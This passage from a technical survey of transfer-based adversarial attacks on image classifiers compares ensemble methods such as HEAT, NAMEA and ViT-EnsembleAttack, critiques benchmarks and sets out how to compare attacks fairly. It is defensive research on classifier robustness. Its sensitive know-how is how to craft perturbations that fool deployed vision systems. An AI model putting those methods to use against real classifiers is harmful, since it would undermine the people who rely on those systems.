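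Ma's group used the same four small source networks as AdaEA, with ε = 8 and ten steps of 0.8. The table shows average success on eight unseen networks with I-FGSM:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 13.0% | 53.3% | 18.4% |
| SVRE | 23.8% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| AdaEA | 32.3% | 60.7% | 38.3% |
| HEAT | 40.3% | 61.6% | 44.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the shared direction alone accounted for 19 of the 27 points gained over equal weights, and the two weights added the other 8. With MI-FGSM on the same dataset, HEAT's lead over SVRE was smaller, 63.1% to 60.5%.

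Those MI-FGSM results come from a second comparison, whose settings are less certain. Its I-FGSM figures for SVRE match those in the AdaEA paper to two decimal places on all eight networks. That paper used 20 steps of size 2, so the attacks in this comparison probably didn't all run with the same settings.

HEAT also can't make up for architectures missing from the source models. With only ResNet-18 and Inception v3 as sources, it raised the attack success rate on transformers from 3.3% to 5.4%. Adding the two small transformers as sources let HEAT raise that rate from 10.0% to 47.0%.

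With one source model, HEAT's first weight becomes 0/0 and its second also divides by zero. If the code sets both weights to 1, HEAT takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient from the starting image, so it is another look-ahead attack.

### NAMEA: using the regions a network ignores

Zou and colleagues start from their finding that the regions one architecture ignores often matter to the other. Their attack, NAMEA, uses Grad-CAM, a method that maps which regions of an image support a network's answer. Each of its ten outer steps contains two inner loops of 16 iterations:

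1. Starting from xₜ, take 16 sign steps, each on one source model. The order is random, but every model gets a turn in each round of four. Keep the last gradient, g_tr.
2. Start again from xₜ and take 16 steps on the same models in the same order. Before each gradient, use Grad-CAM to find the regions with an importance of at least 0.6 and replace them with random noise. Keep the last gradient, g_te.
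3. Set g_te to zero in the regions that were last covered with noise, add it to g_tr, and take a sign step from xₜ along the sum.

The paper describes the first loop as using the attended regions, but that loop's gradient covers the whole image. Only the last gradient from each loop enters the outer step, and both come from the same model. The other 30 gradients only determine the points where the attack computes those two. NAMEA is therefore closer to using the models in turn, with a long look-ahead, than to averaging them.

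During the second loop, another module enlarges gradients in the middle layers of convolutional networks and shrinks the weaker gradient channels in transformers.

The table shows average attack success on ImageNet at ε = 8 against nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. The source models are again ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny. DI-MI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding before each gradient computation. The times are for DI-MI-FGSM.

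| Attack | Transformers, I-FGSM | Convolutional, I-FGSM | Transformers, DI-MI-FGSM | Convolutional, DI-MI-FGSM | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 20.3% | 27.6% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 0.03 |
| SVRE | 18.9% | 32.4% | 55.8% | 70.4% | 0.21 |
| AdaEA | 30.8% | 41.6% | 54.8% | 63.9% | 0.10 |
| CWA | 30.5% | 21.3% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 0.05 |
| SMER | 32.6% | 38.7% | 72.1% | 78.5% | 0.70 |
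| NAMEA | 46.7% | 51.0% | 77.5% | 83.7% | 0.91 |

Zou and colleagues report that NAMEA outperforms AdaEA by an average of 15.0 percentage points and SMER by 9.6. Its lead over SMER shrinks as the base attack gets stronger, from about 13 points with I-FGSM to about 5 with DI-MI-FGSM. In a small test of 100 images per attack on commercial image-recognition services, NAMEA and SMER were only three to five points apart with DI-MI-FGSM.

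Removing the second loop lowered average success by 9.2 points, removing the first by 7.4, and removing the rescaling by about 2. Each loop accounts for half the gradients, so the first two drops could partly reflect less computation. Zou's group therefore tested versions that kept two images per inner iteration but shuffled and rotated blocks of the second image instead of masking it, and NAMEA still did best. Masking the ignored regions or random patches worked less well than masking the important regions. The mask's position therefore seems to matter, as well as the number of gradients.

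With one source model, NAMEA still uses both loops and the mask. It becomes a look-ahead attack that adds a gradient from the whole image to a gradient from the image with its most important regions hidden.

### ViT-EnsembleAttack: altering the source transformers

Cao and colleagues change the source models as well as the weight given to each one. They make three random variants of each source transformer. The first drops some of its attention heads, the parallel units that relate parts of the image to each other. The second multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes each layer's features with a shuffled copy of those features.

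Too much randomness would ruin the gradients, so Bayesian optimisation tunes the amount for each variant. This search tries 50 settings, crafts images on the variant with each one, and scores each setting by how often its images fool the other source models. The search runs once, before the attack, on a separate set of images.

The attack itself runs all the variants twice per step, adds up the losses for each original model, and weights the totals:

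wᵢ = Lᵢ^(−b) / Σⱼ Lⱼ^(−b), with b = 2

The paper also includes the largest loss in this formula, but it cancels out. With losses of 4 and 1, the weights are 0.06 and 0.94, so the attack now concentrates on the model it has fooled least. The step size is 3ε/T, three times the usual value.

Cao's group used ViT-B, PiT-B, DeiT-B and Visformer-S as sources, with ε = 16 and ten steps. Averaged over four base attacks, ViT-EnsembleAttack beat SMER by 4.6 points on transformers and 15.3 on convolutional networks. These are the results when they added the three changes separately and together:

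| Changes to the plain attack | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.5% | 48.1% |
| Weights | 78.6% | 52.6% |
| Larger steps | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| Weights and larger steps | 89.2% | 66.9% |
| Variants | 93.4% | 78.8% |
| Variants and weights | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| Variants and larger steps | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| All three | 98.4% | 88.3% |

The variants help most, followed by the larger steps. With both in place, the weights add only 0.4 and 0.2 points. SMER and the other competing methods used the usual step size of 1.6. Without the larger steps, ViT-EnsembleAttack's lead over SMER would be about 2 points on transformers and 8 on convolutional networks.

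With one source model, the weight is always 1, and the amount of randomness can't be tuned by testing on other source models. If the tester sets it some other way, the attack becomes I-FGSM or MI-FGSM with larger steps, averaged over random variants of one transformer.

### DRAP: a separate worst case for each model

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, extend the search for flat regions to source models whose gradients disagree. Their earlier attack, RAP, moves the image in the direction that most weakens the attack, then computes the gradient there. The new version, DRAP, finds a separate move for each source model, because a move that weakens the attack on a convolutional network may not weaken it on a transformer.

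Zheng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on an image's expected failure rate on unseen models. The bound has three terms, which measure how well the image works on the sources, how sharp the loss is around it, and how much the population of targets differs from the population of sources. The third term covers targets of a different kind from the sources, which Yao and colleagues' main theorem leaves out. The bound justifies seeking flatness and diverse sources together, but an attacker who knows nothing about the target can't compute the third term. Zheng and colleagues report significant improvements over 23 other attacks.

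With one source model, DRAP makes a single adverse move before computing each gradient, as RAP does, so it still searches for flat regions.

### Better weights or more computation?

All these methods take more computation than plain averaging. Cao and colleagues measured and compared the computation several of them need on the same sources. The table gives average success on eight transformers over the same four base attacks. It also gives computation relative to plain averaging, excluding the one-time tuning, which took about as much computation as 16 plain attacks on the whole test set.

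| Attack | Step size | Success | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 1.6 | 70.5% | 1 |
| Equal weights | 4.8 | 87.1% | 1 |
| AdaEA | 1.6 | 85.1% | 5.7 |
| SVRE | 1.6 | 93.0% | 9.0 |
| SMER | 1.6 | 93.8% | 18.6 |
| ViT-EnsembleAttack | 4.8 | 98.4% | 6.0 |

(One target, an adversarially trained ViT-B, failed on 97% to 98% of images under every attack. This looks like a fault in the test, and it slightly narrows the differences.)

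Plain averaging with larger steps did better than AdaEA with less than a fifth of the computation. With a step size of ε/T, a pixel can reach the perturbation limit ε only if it moves in the same direction at all T steps. Pixels probably change direction more often when source models disagree, so this step size puts plain averaging at a disadvantage in the tests where methods like AdaEA show their largest gains. CWA's main experiments also used steps of 3.2, twice the usual size.

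Using more gradients doesn't necessarily improve transfer. When Xiong and colleagues ran equal-weight MI-FGSM with up to 360 gradients, as many as SVRE uses in ten steps, its success rate on unseen networks fell. But their algorithm sets α = ε/T, so if this test followed it, each of the 90 steps was only 0.18 levels. A fixed step size might have given a different result, as it did for attacks on a single network. In a similar test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, CWA with five steps outperformed the other attacks at every number of steps they tried. Since CWA uses twice as much computation per step, its lead in that test can't come from computation alone.

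An attacker could also use the extra computation to add source models. When Zou and colleagues went from four sources to eight, average success with equal weights and DI-MI-FGSM rose from about 56% to 72%. With only four sources, AdaEA reached 59%, SMER 75% and NAMEA 80%. One of the added sources was also a target, but this can account for at most 2.4 points of the 16-point gain. For a tester who has more models available, adding four of them therefore raises success much more than AdaEA's weights do, and almost as much as SMER, which took over 20 times as long as plain averaging.

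SVRE's performance depends heavily on its implementation. With MI-FGSM, it did 22 points better than equal weights on transformers in Cao's tests, but 14 points worse over all eight targets in tests by Chen, Yin and colleagues. Chen, Yin and colleagues ran four inner iterations and called this the default, but the default is four per source model, which would have been 16 in their tests. The two sets of tests also used different source models and datasets, so the shorter loop may explain only part of the gap.

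The evidence that weights matter by themselves is strongest where one source's gradient would otherwise dominate another's, as with the ResNet-18 added to three transformers. To separate this effect from the rest, one could divide each model's gradient by its own norm, average the results, and tune the step size. This requires no more gradient computations than plain averaging, but none of the comparisons above includes it.

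## Comparing attacks fairly and reporting the result

In Cao's tests, tripling the step size raised the success rate of plain averaging by 16.6 points, while AdaEA's weights raised it by 14.6. A setting that a paper mentions only briefly can therefore matter more than the method it proposes. Two success rates can be compared fairly only if the attacks ran under the same conditions and used similar amounts of computation.

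### Matching the conditions

Both attacks need to use the same norm and ε, measured on the images that reach the target. Wang and colleagues criticize several studies for testing floating-point arrays, because a real attacker usually has to send an image file. They advise saving every image as a PNG or JPG before testing. The format matters because PNG only rounds pixel values to whole numbers, while JPG compression can undo part of the perturbation or push a value past ε.

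The number and size of the steps should match too, unless the tester tunes them for each attack. In that case, the tester should tune the baseline as much as the new method, and tune both on images and target models that are not used in the final comparison.

The images also affect the rate. Wang's 1,000 images appear to be the development set of the NIPS 2017 contest. Kurakin and colleagues built that set from pictures that had never been in a public dataset, so entrants couldn't have overfitted to them. Researchers have used the 1,000 public images for nine years and have probably tuned many attacks on them.

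Filtering the images also changes the rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* kept 500 images that every source and target model classified correctly before the attack. This removes errors that the attack didn't cause, but it also removes images close to some model's decision boundary, so the rates are probably lower than they would be if only the target had to classify the images correctly.

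Two papers that both name ResNet-50 may have used different networks, because Torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation. Wang's group reports that these are more robust than the old weights. Input size also matters, and Wang's group shrank its images from 299 to 224 pixels.

The same attack can perform differently in different libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* scores each implementation by how close it comes, over a range of ε, to the best result of any tested attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Such differences often came from details like the number of restarts or the loss function. These results are for white-box attacks, but a badly implemented baseline would also make a new transfer attack look better than it is.

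### Counting gradients

An attack with T steps, K source models and N gradients per model at each step computes T × K × N gradients per image. This formula doesn't fit SVRE and some other attacks, so their gradients have to be counted separately.

| Attack | Source models | Gradients per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, ten steps | 1 | 10 |
| Plain averaging, ten steps | 4 | 40 |
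| SEA, drawing four networks at each of ten steps | 20 | 40 |
| GGS, ten steps | 1 | 200 |
| SVRE, ten steps | 4 | 360 |
| AFA, ten steps | 1 | 800 |

AFA on one network computes 20 times as many gradients as plain averaging on four, so "single-source" doesn't mean cheap.

Running time roughly follows the count when the networks are of similar size. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* includes times and memory for MI-FGSM with a pool of four source models:

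| Networks used at each step | Average success | Minutes | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 45.2% | 5.4 | 18.4 GB |
| The same three | 40.6% | 4.5 | 13.3 GB |
| Three drawn from four | 45.2% | 4.6 | 13.3 GB |
| Two drawn from four | 44.4% | 3.1 | 11.2 GB |

Counting only gradients misses the forward passes that some attacks use to set their weights. AttackBench, the benchmark behind *Evaluating the Evaluators*, therefore counts forward and backward passes toward the same budget. With four source models, HEAT computes eight gradients per step, twice as many as plain averaging. It also runs 16 extra forward passes, for a total of 32 passes, four times as many as plain averaging. Queries to the target should be counted separately, since an attacker may have to pay for them or get caught making them.

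To compare methods using the same amount of computation, a tester can add source models to the baseline or run it for more steps. The step size should stay fixed as steps are added, because shrinking it to ε/T can weaken the baseline.

### Sampling error

If an attack fools a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Images | Margin at 50% success | Margin at 90% success |
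| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, an attack that fails on all 100 images could still have a true success rate of about 3%.

When two attacks are tested on separate sets of 1,000 images and both succeed about 50% of the time, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. Most papers test both attacks on the same images, which helps because only images on which exactly one attack succeeds affect the difference. If there are 100 such images among the 1,000, the margin on a small difference is about 2 points, and if there are 20, it is 0.9 points. Papers should report this count because it can't be calculated from the two success rates alone. A lead of five images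 or fewer is never significant at the 5% level, even if the other attack does not succeed on any image where the leading one fails.

Some published differences fail this test. NAMEA beat SMER by three to five percentage points on commercial recognition services, but each attack was tested on 100 images, so the lead is at most five images on any one service. In Wang's benchmark, AdaEA and equal weights differ by one image on ViT, one on Visformer and two on Swin. On PiT, AdaEA succeeds on 12 fewer images, which would be significant only if the two attacks had different outcomes on fewer than about 38 images.

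An image that is hard to attack on one network is often hard on others, so testing 1,000 images on 13 target models doesn't give 13,000 independent trials. The targets are also a small sample. In the same benchmark, MBA beats equal weights by 8.1 to 21.5 points on the four transformers, or by 16.6 on average. Treating those four as a random sample of transformers gives that average a margin of error of about 9.5 points, much more than the sampling of images contributes.

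### TransferBench

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that combine several source models with a few queries to the target. Such an attack crafts an image on the sources, sends it to the target, uses the answer to adjust, for example, the models' weights, and tries again. The paper argues that earlier tests were biased towards these attacks because they did not account for how much the choice of sources matters, used targets with no special robustness, and did not establish whether the queries were needed.

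The slides by Brau and colleagues list eight such attacks and the number of source models each one used:

| Attack | Year | Source models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SubSpace | 2019 | 3 |
| SimbaODS | 2020 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 2020 | 3 |
| GFCS | 2022 | 4 |
| BASES (Cai and colleagues) | 2022 | 20 |
| GAA | 2024 | 4 |
| DSA | 2024 | 3 |
| DSWEA | 2025 | 10 |

An attack with 20 sources has an advantage over one with three even before it sends any queries, so the rates in the original papers can't be compared directly. Some of the sources were also chosen with knowledge of the targets. For its main CIFAR-10 experiments, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) used the source ensembles that had transferred best to its normal and robust target models. According to the paper, a real attacker could do the same by trying several ensembles first, which would take extra queries.

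TransferBench tests the attacks in three kinds of scenario. In the homogeneous scenario, the source models resemble the target, and in the heterogeneous one, they come from different families. The third repeats the homogeneous scenario with robust target models. Across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this gives 17 settings according to the abstract and 16 according to the project page. The project page also lists 15 attacks and 11 target models, eight of them for ImageNet. The 15 attacks include baselines that never query the target, and a "naive average" that weights every source equally and queries the target only to check whether the attack has succeeded.

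Brau and colleagues give every attack the same query budget and measure its success rate and its average number of queries per success. The average can mislead on its own. Suppose attack A fools the target on 50 of 100 images at the first query and never on the rest. Attack B also fools it on 50 images at the first query, and on 30 more after ten queries each. A averages one query per success and B averages 4.4, although B is the better attack.

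The existing methods did worse than the baselines in every scenario. Success depended mostly on the source models: it was high when they resembled the target and dropped sharply when they came from a different family. Attacking robust targets remained an open problem. Brau and colleagues also found that adjusting the attack in response to queries never beat the naive average.

Queries help even an attacker who uses them only to check for success, because each one allows another try. If every new image had an independent 40% chance of fooling the target, at least one of three tries would succeed 78% of the time. Real attempts on one photograph are far from independent, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, a fair baseline for a query attack must get the same number of tries.

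### The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues

Wang's group tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under one set of rules, at ε = 16 with ten steps, or 300 for targeted attacks. The 13 target models are four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Most attacks use ResNet-50 as their only source. The ensemble attacks use all four convolutional networks, so their success on those four is a white-box result. These averages separate the three groups:

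| Ensemble attack | Four sources (white-box) | Four transformers | Five defences | Overall average in the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 66.8% |
| SVRE | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 66.2% |
| AdaEA | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 67.1% |
| CWA | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 59.7% |
| SMER | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 65.3% |
| LGV | 91.3% | 44.6% | 44.1% | 58.8% |
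| MBA | 98.9% | 71.0% | 56.6% | 74.1% |

Wang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that attacks which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients do better. Of the four attacks they cite, SVRE, CWA and SMER have lower overall averages than equal weights, and AdaEA is only 0.3 points higher. Only MBA clearly improves on equal weights, and it samples variants of a network's weights rather than reweighting different networks.

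The targeted ensemble results are harder to use. SVRE produced the target class on 9.2% of images for ResNet-50, and AdaEA on 0.5% for VGG-16. If the sources were the same four networks, both attacks failed in a white-box test with 300 steps, which suggests a fault or unsuitable settings. An equally weighted ensemble produced the target class on at least 98.9% of images for three of the four networks, but on at most 0.9% for any transformer.

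The main criticism in the benchmark is that papers use weak baselines. DEM, an early attack that averages gradients over several resized copies of the image, scores 68.1%. Of the 15 image-transformation attacks listed after it, seven score lower and one ties. Some papers on such attacks compared them only with gradient-based methods, which tend to be weaker. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM, ten score below it.

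Differences in computation partly excuse this. VMI-FGSM samples many gradients at each step, while AI-FGTM, one of the ten, computes only one, so falling behind at the same number of steps doesn't show that AI-FGTM is worse for the same computation. Wang's group asks future papers to report how much computation their attacks use, but the benchmark's result tables contain only success rates. An earlier benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, 2023), was also a response to unfair comparisons and to tests with too few source and target models. It covered more than 30 methods on ten ImageNet networks.

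### Why the results disagree

CWA raised the success rate from about 20% to 71% in its original paper but lowered it by 14.7 points on transformers in Wang's benchmark. In the original test, one source model was a smaller relative of the target, so CWA could gain by making the attack depend more on that model. In Wang's tests, no source model resembled the transformers.

The same explanation works less well for SVRE. With MI-FGSM, SVRE gained 9.5 points over equal weights when attacks made on convolutional networks were tested on a convolutional target. It gained 22 points from transformers to transformers, and nothing in Wang's tests from convolutional networks to transformers. This fits the SMER paper, *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024), which reports that existing ensemble attacks do well within one kind of architecture and much worse across kinds. But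 in Cao's tests SVRE also did well from transformers to convolutional networks, so differences in code or in the length of its inner loop probably matter too.

In TransferBench, Brau's group attributes most of the gains they observed to the similarity of the sources. In Wang's benchmark, by contrast, the attack algorithm made a large difference. With ResNet-50 as the only source, average success on the four transformers ranged from 12.3% for I-FGSM to 94.8% for OPS. These findings can both be right because TransferBench mainly compares ways of using queries to refine an ensemble attack, while OPS changes how the attack computes each gradient. The TransferBench finding therefore shouldn't be generalized to every transfer attack.

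Rankings also go out of date. *BlackboxBench* ranked SIA, which transforms blocks of the image separately, first among untargeted transfer attacks. In Wang's benchmark, SIA ranks sixth among the image-transformation attacks, behind five that appear later in the benchmark's chronological list.

### When the held-out model is a relative of the sources

A model counts as "held out" if the attack never used its gradients, even if a close relative was among the source models. When *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* changed only the fourth source model, the attack's success rate on DeiT-B was 63.7% with ResNet-50, 84.4% with the transformer ViT-B and 93.8% with CaiT-S, a close relative of DeiT.

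If a paper reports the 93.8% as its success rate on an unseen model, the figure is correct for DeiT-B, but a reader whose classifier has no relative among the sources should expect a rate closer to 63.7%. The overlap therefore adds about 30 points, mostly from including any transformer. Switching from ViT-B to CaiT-S adds another 9.4 points on DeiT-B, but it also adds 6.1 on PiT-B, so most of that gain may come from CaiT-S being a better source in general, and only about three points from its close relation to DeiT.

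The choice of target models can reverse a ranking. In Zou's tests with I-FGSM, CWA succeeded on 30.5% of images against transformers and 21.3% against convolutional networks, compared with 20.3% and 27.6% for equal weights. At these rates, equal weights would lead by an average of 25.8% to 23.6% on one transformer and three convolutional networks, but CWA would lead by 28.2% to 22.1% on three transformers and one convolutional network.

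*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, reports that an ensemble attack succeeded 92.3% of the time in black-box tests, only 1.1 percentage points less than in white-box tests. The study pairs source and target models from the same architecture family, so the small gap is weak evidence of how well the attack would transfer to a hospital's classifier from another family.

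Attacks also transfer better to an adversarially trained model when the source model was adversarially trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which averaged each result over 32 pairs of source and target models and 2,000 images, found that robust targets resisted images from ordinary sources but were surprisingly vulnerable to images from other robust models. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that advanced black-box attacks struggled even against simple adversarially trained models, and that success depended on whether the source and target were similarly robust. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, one ensemble of five models fooled a normal CIFAR-10 network 63.5% of the time and a robust one 9.5% of the time. A low success rate on a robust target may therefore mean only that all the source models were ordinary networks.

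### What to report

A reader can judge a transfer result if the report gives:

- the norm, ε and its scale, the step size, the number of steps, the starting point and the momentum
- the loss, and for an ensemble the averaging rule and the weights
- the exact weights, input size and training method of every source and target, with any close relatives pointed out
- where the images came from, how many there were, how the tester filtered them, and the file format
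- what counts as a success, and each target's accuracy on the clean images
- success on the source models, since an attack that fails there is probably broken
- forward passes, gradients and queries per image, with a baseline at the same cost
- a separate rate for each target, the margin of error, and the number of images on which two compared attacks disagree
- for an attack with random parts, the spread over several runs

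It also helps to include a harder test, which may show a difference between two attacks that both fool nearly every target in the usual test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds targeted attacks at ε = 16, because untargeted success can overstate transfer, and at ε = 4 as a deliberately strict check.

### Applying the result to a deployed classifier

A successful image proves that the network that misclassified it can fail within the budget. It proves the same about a deployed classifier only if the tester sent the image to that classifier through the same resizing, compression and other processing as a user's image. A success rate on stand-in models predicts the rate on the deployed one only as far as the stand-ins resemble it, which an outsider often can't check.

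A low success rate is even weaker evidence. The attacker may have better source models, or may be able to query the classifier and try again. Many attackers also don't care which image works. If 5% of attacked images fool the classifier, an attacker who can try 100 images has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, assuming the images succeed independently.

White-box tests give some information about transfer, since *RobustBlack* found that models optimised to withstand strong white-box attacks such as AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better. An operator who holds the weights can run both white-box and black-box tests on the deployed network with its real preprocessing.
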